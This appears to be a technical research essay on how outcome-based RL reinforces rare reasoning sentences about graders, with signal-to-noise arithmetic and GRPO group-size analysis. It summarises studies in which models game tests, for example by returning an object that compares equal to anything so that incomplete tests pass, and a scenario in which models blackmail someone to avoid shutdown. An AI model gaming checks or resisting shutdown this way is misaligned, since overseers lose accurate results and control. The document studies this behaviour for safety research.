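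Some tasks require the model to write out its reasoning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle that gives a model the links of two chains in scrambled order, together with a starting point, and asks for the end of that point's chain. Under standard assumptions from complexity theory, no transformer (the usual network design for language models) with a fixed number of layers can always answer it in one step. The paper proves that outcome rewards can teach a one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, provided the training data contain enough easy cases that need only a few links. The reward gap between rollouts that write out the links and those that don't persists, because the model always needs the links. A guess that the tests check only the format is much simpler, and the model could easily learn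 to act on it without writing it down. It may still have to write out its reasoning to find a complicated way to exploit the tests.

### How much the reasoning affects the answer

Controlled training runs on many tasks show how often reasoning becomes dispensable. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used two measures. For *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning off after each token k and made the model answer at once. They compared pₖ, the probability of its original answer at that point, with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning of T tokens:

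causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution consists of the chances of giving and not giving that answer. A score of zero means the answer was settled before the reasoning began. To measure *sufficiency*, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had a second model, GPT-4o mini, infer it from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scored 1 if both attempts gave the same result and 0 otherwise.

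The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles, using GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same questions without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well, finishing about 5 percentage points ahead on average. On tasks where either measure was high, training with reasoning finished 18 points ahead.

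Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The pattern was similar on the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) likewise found that on an easier general-knowledge test, researchers could often read DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from its internal activity well before the reasoning stated it, but they could hardly ever do so on difficult science questions.

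Tasks with high causal importance before training tended to keep it (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the same was true of sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.62. On eight tasks where both measures had collapsed, training the model on 64 worked solutions beforehand raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4. This fits Biddulph's race, in which an explicit route survives better if it is already common. But useless text can disappear even when the reward does not penalise length. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the reasoning of another model, Llama 3.2-3B, shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

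Cutting reasoning short is an imperfect test of whether the model uses it. *CRoS* (2026) argues that the method does not separate the causal role of the reasoning from the information that the cut removes. In its experiments, models rewarded for a high score tended to write less useful reasoning, which made their answers depend more on guesswork. The score also covers a whole chain of reasoning. A model could ignore most of its reasoning and still depend on one remark about the tests, or depend on its calculations and ignore the remark.

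### Exploits that came before the thought

Cheating on tests seems to be the clearest case where a thought about the grader should help, because the model apparently has to notice a weakness before it can use it. To see how often that happens, researchers at the research group EleutherAI built programming problems with deliberately faulty checkers, each open to one kind of exploit. One checker accepted any program that contained a certain string. The prompts included hints about the weakness. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on some kinds of exploit and tested it on others, then searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

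| Training checkpoint | Successful exploits with no exploit-related words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 98.9% of the way through the reasoning |
| 15 | 35 of 56 (62.5%) | 74.0% of the way through |
| 44 | 32 of 192 (16.7%) | 41.0% of the way through |

In the early exploits, ordinary reasoning seemed to end by accident in code that fooled the checker. Deliberate exploits became common later, so explicit thoughts about the grader mostly followed the behaviour. If reinforcement learning worked the same way, it would first reward exploits without such thoughts. The thoughts would then spread along with the behaviour, or because they made it more reliable.

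But the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. Imitation can raise the rate of exploits even if they earn no reward. The early counts are also small, with 4 exploits at checkpoint 6 and 56 at checkpoint 15. And some of the apparently accidental exploits may have involved a thought about the grader, because the word search would miss a sentence like "the hidden tests probably only check the output format", which is about the grader but contains none of the listed words.

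Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a similar progression under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on programming problems with incomplete tests. In their example, the model at step 40 returns an object that compares equal to anything, and its reasoning appears to treat this as a real solution to the task. At step 80, the reasoning expresses uncertainty about this. At step 140, the model writes that the object solves nothing but that "the tests will still accept it".

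So the open acknowledgement came late here too, but the model could predict test results before then. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Scores on all three questions rose before exploits became frequent. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activity, it exploited the tests less. That is evidence that knowledge about the grader contributes to exploits. The knowledge doesn't have to appear as a sentence in the reasoning, since the model revealed more of it when questioned than it wrote there.

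EleutherAI originally aimed to estimate how often a model would exploit a checker while exploits were still too rare to count directly. The researchers used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. They started the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to exploits, taken from a copy of the model trained to exploit. They then weighted each exploit by how likely the original model was to write that opening, relative to the copy. If the original model was a thousand times less likely to write it, the exploit counted as a thousandth of one.

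At the first checkpoint the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, but direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times as high. At checkpoint 15 the estimate was 5 in 100 million and the measured rate was 4.5 in 1,000. The estimates approached the measured rates only once exploits were fairly common. The early estimates were so low because the borrowed openings were already about exploits, whereas most early exploits grew out of ordinary reasoning. An estimate of the base rate q that relies on a few plausible wordings could be too low for the same reason. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would later pass a rate of 10%, but it mostly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material.

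### Measuring the gap

The discussion in *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* leaves open whether models' reasoning about graders in ordinary training is instrumental. There are two main ways to find out.

The simpler method is to group rollouts by prompt and, within each group, compare the mean reward of those that contain the sentence with the mean reward of those that don't. It can use rollouts that training has already produced, and it controls for differences in difficulty between prompts. But it doesn't separate the benefit of the sentence from the effects of earlier decisions in the rollout, or of anything else that influences both the sentence and the reward. The estimate can even have the wrong sign, as with the model that mentions the tests mainly when it is stuck.

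The alternative is Zhang's comparison of continuations from the same text with and without the sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for each sentence in 20 solutions to competition mathematics problems, with 100 continuations in each condition. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. When they forced an immediate answer, as the causal-importance test does, calculations had the largest effect. They argue that forcing an answer underestimates the effect of a plan whose benefits depend on steps the model has not yet written.

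Resampling removes the influence of everything before the sentence, but the result depends on what replaces that sentence. The replacement may be a paraphrase, so Bogdan and colleagues kept only continuations that began with a sufficiently different sentence. The thought may also return later, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until it stayed absent. They applied this to test scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model carried out the blackmail, while sentences in which the model planned it had more effect. A sentence that seems to state the motive for an action may therefore be a by-product. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences had much smaller effects than sentences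 the model produced at that point, so pasting in a remark about the grader would probably understate its effect.

Gerson and Aditya, in *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, used both methods on actions instead of sentences. They had OpenAI's o3 play a large version of noughts and crosses that it could win by cheating or by paying for hints. It cheated more often in rollouts where it tried to read the opponent's source code. Resampling from before and after the attempt suggested that the attempt itself made cheating more likely, even though such attempts always failed and revealed nothing. They resampled only four rollouts, with 20 continuations at each point.

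Small gaps need far more continuations. If the true pass rates are 30% with the sentence and 25% without it, 100 continuations of each kind give a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 0.063, which is larger than the gap of 0.05. About 640 of each would bring the standard error down to half the gap, but only for one prefix. The average gap over the prefixes that training reaches, weighted by how often the sentence occurs there, shows whether training will reinforce the sentence's own words. The simple comparison within prompts is better for predicting whether the sentence will become more common overall, because it also reflects any increase in the earlier text that leads to the sentence.

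## Base rate, reward variance and the number of occurrences needed

The sampling error that makes a small gap hard to measure also affects training. An update uses only the rollouts that the run produces, and a sentence that helps on average may still appear in several failures in a row. The expected push q(1 − q)Δ becomes visible only if the sentence occurs often enough for this noise to average out.

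### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose that a run produces N rollouts, that training subtracts the mean reward from each, and that a sentence has base rate q. The sentence then appears in about Nq rollouts. Each appearance pushes its log-odds up or down by roughly the advantage of that rollout, multiplied by the step size. For a rare sentence, this advantage averages about Δ and has a standard deviation of about σ. The pushes add up to NqΔ on average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows only with the square root of the number of appearances and comes to σ√(Nq). Dividing the average total by the noise gives

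signal-to-noise ratio ≈ NqΔ / (σ√(Nq)) = Δ√(Nq) / σ

The noise term is roughly the typical size of the total push on an equally common sentence that has no connection to reward. Rollouts without the sentence also add noise, but at a base rate of one in ten thousand, that noise is only 1% as large as the noise from rollouts with it. Chance reverses the direction of the total push in about 16% of runs at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, about 2% at a ratio of 2, and about 0.1% at a ratio of 3. The step size multiplies signal and noise equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore measures how reliable the direction of the push is, but not how far the sentence's probability moves.

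*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives a more general result for any direction in which an update can move a model's weights. If a single rollout has signal-to-noise ratio s, then about 1/s² rollouts, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence, are enough to recover the sign of the expected push. For the sentence, s is Δ√q/σ, so the number of rollouts is again about (σ/Δ)²/q.

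N and q enter the formula only as their product Nq, the occurrence count. A count of (σ/Δ)² gives a ratio of 1, a ratio of 2 requires four times that count, and a ratio of 3 requires nine times. The table uses a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a target ratio of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the value for a task with a 50% pass rate.

| Reward gap Δ | Occurrences needed | Rollouts needed | Steps of 512 rollouts |
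|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 million | 1,950 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 25 million | 48,800 |

Dividing the gap by five multiplies every requirement by 25. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 would require a tenth as many rollouts and steps, but the same number of occurrences. The first row is the least exact because the normal approximation is poor for four occurrences. Even if the sentence were unrelated to reward, all four rollouts containing it would pass one time in sixteen. A run with an expected count of 4 also has a 9% chance of containing the sentence at most once.

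R1-Zero's 10,400 steps were enough for the first two rows but less than a quarter of what the third requires. If the remark about the output format raises the pass rate from 25% to 30%, σ is about 0.43 and a ratio of 2 requires 300 occurrences. A run as long as R1-Zero's would contain roughly 530, which gives a ratio of about 2.7, so the total push would almost certainly be upwards. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the total push would be downwards in roughly three runs out of ten.

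### Never sampled, or sampled and swamped

A sentence with a positive gap may never appear during training, in which case the size of the gap has no effect. The chance that a run contains no example is about e^(−Nq), which is 37% for an occurrence count Nq of 1 and 90% for a count of 0.1. If the remark about the format had a base rate of 1 in 10 million, a run the size of R1-Zero's would have a 59% chance of never producing it.

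The same problem limits what models learn about difficult tasks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that a base model solved 24% of a hard set of training problems when given 64 attempts at each. If a few percent of attempts succeed, fewer than half of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. The paper identifies the first success as the bottleneck on new problems.

When the count is above 1 but below (σ/Δ)², the sentence appears, but chance outweighs the effect of the gap. The remark with a gap of 0.01 falls in this range, since it occurs 530 times and a ratio of 1 requires 1,875 occurrences. A larger gap would help here, though it would not help a sentence that never appears. Doubling the gap raises the ratio as much as quadrupling the number of rollouts.

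A gap can be small because the thought helps only when something else rare also happens. *LongRLVR* (2026), which studies how models learn to select the relevant passages of a long text, derives that the push on selecting one passage is the same product of p(1 − p) and a reward gap, and proves that the push is also limited by the probability of the event that makes the selection useful. A thought about the tests could likewise depend on a later step. Suppose rollouts normally pass 25% of the time, and the thought guarantees a pass if the model then finds a weakness in the tests but has no effect otherwise. If the model always found the weakness, the gap would be 0.75 and one or two occurrences would give a ratio of 2. If it finds the weakness only 2% of the time, the gap is 0.015 and the same ratio takes about 3,300 occurrences.

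### Assumptions behind the count

The formula treats the base rate as constant. When training reinforces a sentence, it appears more often in later steps, so the formula overstates the number of rollouts needed. If sampling noise early in training makes the sentence rarer, the formula understates that number.

The formula also treats the gap as constant. If the gap closes during training, later occurrences add noise without adding signal, and the formula underestimates the number of occurrences needed. It overestimates that number if the gap widens because the model gets better at acting on the thought.

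The effects of different rollouts are also not fully independent. Suppose 100 occurrences all come from five prompts, and the sentence helps on some prompts but not on others. The total push then depends heavily on which five prompts they were, so the 100 occurrences give less information about the average gap than 100 occurrences on different prompts would. The formula therefore again underestimates how many occurrences are needed.

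The most serious simplification is probably that the table leaves out noise from other text that shares weights with the sentence. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a paper on the Muon optimizer, calculates a signal-to-noise ratio for the whole GRPO update. When the signal is weak, most of the noise comes from variation in the text that is unrelated to reward. If this spillover doubled the noise on the sentence, every number in the table would need to be four times as large. The true factor for a rare remark could be much higher.

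### The two roles of reward variance

In the formula, σ is noise, and halving it doubles the ratio if the gap stays the same. But a reward gap cannot exist without reward variance. The covariance of two quantities is never larger than the product of their standard deviations, so

|Cov(S, R)| ≤ σ·√(q(1 − q))

If every rollout of a prompt earns the same reward, σ is zero and so is the expected push on every sentence. For a rare sentence, the inequality restricts the gap only when σ is tiny. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a σ of 0.5, the upper limit on the gap is 50, but rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway. With a σ of 0.001, the limit is 0.1.

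A lower reward variance reduces the number of occurrences needed only if the standard deviation shrinks by a larger factor than the gap. Suppose the thought doubles the odds of passing. On a task with a 50% pass rate, it raises the rate to 67%, and reaching a ratio of 2 takes 36 occurrences. On a task with a 1% pass rate, it raises the rate only to about 2%. The standard deviation is five times smaller, but the gap is 17 times smaller, so reaching the same ratio takes about 410 occurrences. If the thought instead added 17 percentage points on both tasks, it would take 36 occurrences at a 50% pass rate and one or two at 1%.

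Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of the limit for language models. For a given prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the weights affect the scores of the next token. The mean reward does not appear, so a prompt with uniformly mediocre rewards gives as little to learn from as one with uniformly good rewards. The bound is very loose for a rollout of 20,000 tokens, and its main use is to show that the expected gradient must vanish as σ approaches zero.

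Their experiments separate this effect from sampling noise. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the expected gradient exactly, and first trained the model on wrong labels so that some inputs would start with almost no reward variance. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels quickly did. Larger samples would therefore not have solved the problem. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², compared with the logarithm of 1/σ for supervised fine-tuning.

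Two common forms of rescaling do not remove the limit. Adam, the optimizer that Razin and colleagues used, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with little variance still contributes little compared with other prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, σ, but this only partly compensates. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a gradient that scales with √(p(1 − p)) after the division, where p is the pass rate. Without the division, the factor is p(1 − p). For the same difference between successful and failed text, the expected gradient is therefore smaller at a 1% pass rate than at 50%, by a factor of about 25 without the division and 5 with it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) similarly proves that the GRPO gradient for pass-or-fail rewards is at most proportional to σ, if there is no penalty for distance from an earlier model.

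Recent training results fit this pattern loosely. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the success rate on a problem rose by 0.16 to 0.18 by the next visit if the model had solved it between one and six times out of eight, and by 0.02 to 0.05 at the extremes. The paper describes this as a p(1 − p) shape, but p(1 − p) more than doubles from one success in eight to four in eight, while the measured gains barely changed.

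Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the earlier work to rewards from a reward model, a learned model that scores answers. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models that differed in accuracy and in how widely they spread their scores. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them very similar scores, and Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the correlation between initial reward variance and improvement was 0.98 for the reward used in training and 0.83 for the reward treated as ground truth. Both correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers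 built to have low variance.

A footnote in the same paper warns against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates. For the rare sentence, σ both limits the expected push and determines how widely the actual pushes scatter around it.

### When almost nothing else earns a reward

A rare thought is most likely to be reinforced on a task that rollouts almost always fail without it. Suppose rollouts pass once in 10,000 attempts without the thought and 2% of the time with it. The gap is about 0.02, as in the last row of the table, but rewards without the thought are too rare to add much noise. If the thought occurs 150 times, there is a 95% chance that at least one occurrence is rewarded, compared with 1.5% for an irrelevant sentence that occurs equally often. On the task with a 50% pass rate, a gap of that size needed 2,500 occurrences.

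Failures on such a task are also penalized little. Most groups contain no success, so every advantage is zero and the sentence is not penalized for appearing there. In a group of 16 with one success, and without division by the standard deviation, each failure receives an advantage of −0.06 and the success receives +0.94, so the sentence can appear in many failures before their penalties outweigh a single success. At a 50% pass rate, each failure typically lowers the sentence's probability about as much as a success raises it.

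The signal-to-noise formula underestimates the requirement here, putting it well below one rewarded occurrence, which is impossible. The requirement depends on how often the thought and a reward occur together, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* covers that case. If rewards occur only in an event with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio for one rollout is at most √ε, so recovering the sign of a push takes on the order of 1/ε rollouts. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 2% success rate, ε is 2 in a million, and a 95% chance of at least one rewarded occurrence takes about 3/ε, or 1.5 million rollouts. The proof assumes that all rollouts come from the original model, much as the formula for the sentence assumes a constant base rate.

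A single success is still a poor basis for the update as a whole. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, proved this while training models to recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, a task on which successes were initially scarce. For a group of G rollouts with k successes, the GRPO update is proportional to the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio is

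‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (v₁/k + v₀/(G − k))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the expected gradients of successful and failed rollouts, and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. With one success, averaging does not reduce the term v₁/k. If the variances are equal, a group of 64 with one success has a ratio a quarter as high as a group with 32 successes. With no success, there is no update. Clipping and penalties for moving away from an earlier model cannot help, since they don't add successes. Li and colleagues describe the ratio as increasing with k, but this holds only while failures remain plentiful, because a group with 63 successes and one failure is as noisy as a group with one success and 63 failures.

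So a reward can be strong evidence that one sentence helped, even though the update that follows is mostly noise. If the only successful rollout contains a given one-in-ten-thousand thought, that thought is unlikely to be there by coincidence. But a long rollout contains hundreds of equally rare sentences, and nearly all of them are there by coincidence. The update reinforces them all, and only further successes can separate the useful thought from the rest.

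### A measured threshold

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested a count of this kind directly. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. On a few chests the key never works, but another tool, such as a hammer, does. A good player tries the key and switches after two or three failures. The researchers controlled how rarely a model made this switch by changing the games used for the initial training. They then applied GRPO, normally for 200 steps of 512 attempts.

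Before each run, they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch in time and win. Across 400 runs, the chance of take-off, the point at which a rare pattern starts to grow quickly, was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35 and 90% when it was about 80. While the switch is rare, hardly any group contains two winning occurrences, so the number of groups is close to the number of winning occurrences, though the two counts diverge when groups are large.

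The results also support the view that whether a run learns a rare behavior depends on how many attempts it gets. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the initial games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually earned the reward. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the number of occurrences.

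On a chest that the key cannot open, every attempt that never switches fails. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratio, one winning switch should be distinguishable from noise, yet a typical run needed about 35. One reason is that each success raises the probability of switching only slightly. A lower learning rate raised the required number two- to threefold, even though the step size cancels out of the ratio. Switching early also tends to lose on ordinary chests, which makes the habit less likely. The occurrences in the table are therefore better read as a minimum for a reliable update direction than as a forecast of when switching becomes common.

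The figure of 35 is specific to these games and this training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the researchers have not yet run the test on a model with ordinary pretraining. A thought about a grader would also usually have a much smaller reward gap than using a hammer on a chest that nothing else can open.

### How well sampling can establish a tiny base rate

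Predicting the occurrence count requires an estimate of q, and the obvious way to get one is to sample rollouts before training and look for the sentence. If none of n rollouts contains it, the true rate may still be above zero. A base rate of q produces no examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to recognise when they can't answer a question, uses the exact expression to interpret groups with no correct answers. The upper bound on the success rate is 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16, 8.9% after 32 and 4.6% after 64. A group that fails completely is thus weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem.

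If a developer reads 10,000 rollouts and finds no grader-directed sentence, the base rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a run the size of R1-Zero's would contain about 1,600 occurrences. With a 25% pass rate, that is enough for a ratio of 2 with a gap of only about 0.02. To establish with 95% confidence that such a run would contain fewer than one occurrence on average, the developer would have to sample about 16 million rollouts, three times as many as in the run itself, without finding any.

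A few occurrences still leave the rate uncertain. If the sentence appears four times in 40,000 rollouts, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of that rate to two and a half times it. Narrowing the uncertainty to roughly 20% either way takes about 100 occurrences. EleutherAI used importance sampling to avoid needing so many rollouts, but its early estimates were far too low.

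Errors in recognising the sentence can matter more than sampling error. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier that wrongly flags one rollout in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms for every real example, so someone would have to check the hits by hand. If the classifier misses unusual paraphrases, the 3/n bound applies only to the wordings it can recognise. The bound also applies only to the prompts and sampling settings used in the search. If the thought occurs mainly on a few kinds of task, even a very large sample that leaves them out may contain no examples.

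## What group size changes

A run's occurrence count does not depend on how training divides the rollouts into groups. The group size G still matters because training compares each rollout only with others in its group. G affects the size and noise of each push, the share of groups that produce any push, and the weight of a single success.

### More rollouts, or the same rollouts in larger groups

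A developer can enlarge the groups by sampling more rollouts for the same number of prompts, which costs more computation. Alternatively, the developer can keep the total number of rollouts fixed and use fewer prompts. The two changes affect a rare sentence very differently. A group contains the sentence at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^G. For a base rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Group size | Chance that a group contains the sentence | Occurrences in 10,000 groups | Occurrences in 160,000 rollouts |
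|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 40 | 160 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 160 | 160 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 640 | 160 |
| 256 | 23% | 2,560 | 160 |

With 10,000 groups, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group quadruples the occurrences and therefore doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. Any other way of quadrupling the rollouts would do the same. If the total is fixed at 160,000 rollouts, larger groups leave the number of occurrences at 160 and only concentrate them in slightly fewer groups, about 141 at a group size of 256.

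*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt. Models learned much faster per training example with 64 rollouts, but 5 were more efficient per unit of computation early in training. Both settings reached similar final performance.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) calls the two comparisons prompt-matched and interaction-matched. In one sweep, small transformers had to produce an eight-token sequence exactly. GRPO's final error fell from 19.4% with groups of 4 to 4.4% with groups of 32, then rose to 5.6% with groups of 64. The larger groups also meant more rollouts per prompt, so the improvement may not come from grouping itself. The same caution applies to *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when reward hacking will appear, which lists the number of rollouts among the settings that change when the hacking starts.

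There is no agreed best group size for a fixed budget either. A theoretical bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt when all rollouts use the same amount of compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found in experiments that the best number of rollouts per problem grows with total compute. Both papers concern how well a model learns its tasks overall, and the best group size for that may not be the one that most favours a rare sentence.

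### The update as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that the GRPO update for a prompt is a U-statistic, a type of average over all pairs of observations. Their result applies to GRPO without division by the standard deviation, with the mean reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. In the one-parameter model, where S marks whether a rollout contains the sentence, rollouts i and j contribute

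½ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

With pass-or-fail rewards, a pair contributes +½ if the rollout with the sentence passes and the one without it fails, and −½ if the results are reversed. Every other pair contributes zero. The average over all pairs is the sample covariance between the sentence and the reward, and its expected value is exactly q(1 − q)Δ. A group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs, and a sentence that appears in one rollout can affect only 15 of them.

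The usual baseline includes the rollout's own reward, which reduces the expected push to 1 − 1/G of this value. That is 50% for groups of 2, 75% for groups of 4 and 98% for groups of 64. A higher learning rate can compensate, because the factor is the same for every sentence.

A noisy baseline causes a more lasting problem. If the sentence appears in one rollout, its push depends on that rollout's reward minus the mean of G − 1 other rewards. The variance of this difference is

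σ² + σ²/(G − 1) = σ² × G/(G − 1)

The number of occurrences needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio grows by the same factor. Groups of 2 need twice as many occurrences as they would with a perfectly known baseline, groups of 4 need a third more, and groups of 16 need only 7% more. Groups larger than 16 therefore can't improve the baseline much further.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, calculated the corresponding error for the whole update. With B prompts and G rollouts for each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

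c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the total BG is fixed, larger groups increase the c₁ term, leave the c₂ term unchanged and reduce the c₃ term. The error is smallest at

G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

The measured ratio c₃/c₁ was about 7 for a number-conversion puzzle, 291 for the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 507 for harder mathematics problems. The best group sizes are therefore about 4, 18 and 24. For GSM8K, the error is only 4% higher with groups of 8 than with the best size and 10% higher with groups of 64, but it is 73% higher with groups of 2.

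Gong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several fixed group sizes and the same number of rollouts per step. Its average score on ten mathematics benchmarks was 40.8% with groups of 4, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The formula can't produce a dip at 32, so variation between runs probably matters as much as group size in this range. The formula also leaves out the Adam optimizer, clipping and division by the standard deviation.

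For a single rare sentence, the formula gives a much larger best group size. In the one-parameter model, c₃ is about qσ², while c₁ is the variance of qΔ across prompts, so it shrinks with q². With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a pass rate of 25%, and a gap that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best group size is close to 870. If the sentence instead appears on only 1% of prompts, in 1% of their rollouts, and always with a gap of 0.05, the best size is close to 90. By this calculation, using fewer prompts adds almost no noise to the push on the sentence.

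### Groups without a push

A group is informative, meaning that its rewards are not all equal, with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 25%, this is 68% for groups of 4 and 99% for groups of 16. At a pass rate of 1%, it is only 15% for groups of 16. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use the complementary probability to decide which problems are too hard to provide a reliable signal. More than half of all groups lack a gradient when the pass rate is below about 0.69/G, or 4% for groups of 16.

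The factor 1 − 1/G already averages over groups that give no push, so the larger share of informative groups is not a separate advantage. At a 1% pass rate and a fixed number of rollouts, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 makes each group about three times as likely to be informative, but leaves a quarter as many groups. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected push per rollout rises only from 94% to 98% of the covariance.

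Groups with equal rewards can still affect training. Kaddour removed them from a GRPO run that used each batch for four rounds of updates and penalised distance from an earlier model. The final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. He attributes the increase to losing the penalty on these groups, which pulls the model back towards its state before the update after other groups have moved it. A grader-directed sentence in such a group has an advantage of zero, but the penalty could still change its probability.

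### The weight of a lone success

Dividing by the standard deviation makes group size matter much more. A lone success in a group of G then gets a weight of √(G − 1), compared with 1 − 1/G without the division. The table shows the effect for a prompt with a 1% pass rate. Its last two columns give the average total weight on successes, divided by the number of rollouts. The expected push on the sentence is this value multiplied by the difference in the sentence's frequency between passing and failing rollouts.

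| Group size | Informative groups | Lone success, no division | Lone success, with division | Average weight, no division | Average weight, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 3.9 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 7.9 | 0.010 | 0.067 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0.010 | 0.092 |

With division, increasing the group size from 4 to 256 makes the expected push on this prompt more than five times as large, even if the total number of rollouts stays the same. The hard prompt's weight relative to a prompt with a 50% pass rate also rises, from 4% to 18%. Larger groups therefore favour a thought that mainly helps on very hard tasks. The scaling with √(p(1 − p)) that *Goldilocks RL* derived for the divided update holds only once groups are large enough to contain several successes.

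A correct answer gets the same weight whether it comes from skill or luck. Wang and colleagues classified the answers in a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems and found that 56% belonged to categories small enough to guess from. In the largest category, whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess is right 4.8% of the time. Sixteen random guesses include exactly one correct answer 37% of the time. In that case, the lucky rollout gets a weight of 3.9, and so does any remark about the hidden tests it contains.

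These lucky pushes cancel on average. If an irrelevant sentence appears in a group of 16 with one success, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting +3.9 and otherwise gets −0.26. But a rare sentence may not appear often enough for the pushes to cancel. After ten appearances in such groups, there is a 52% chance that none was in the successful rollout. With groups of 64 and one success each, the chance is 85%. Most runs would then push the irrelevant sentence down slightly, while a few would push it up strongly. On easy prompts the skew reverses, because a lone failure gets −√(G − 1).

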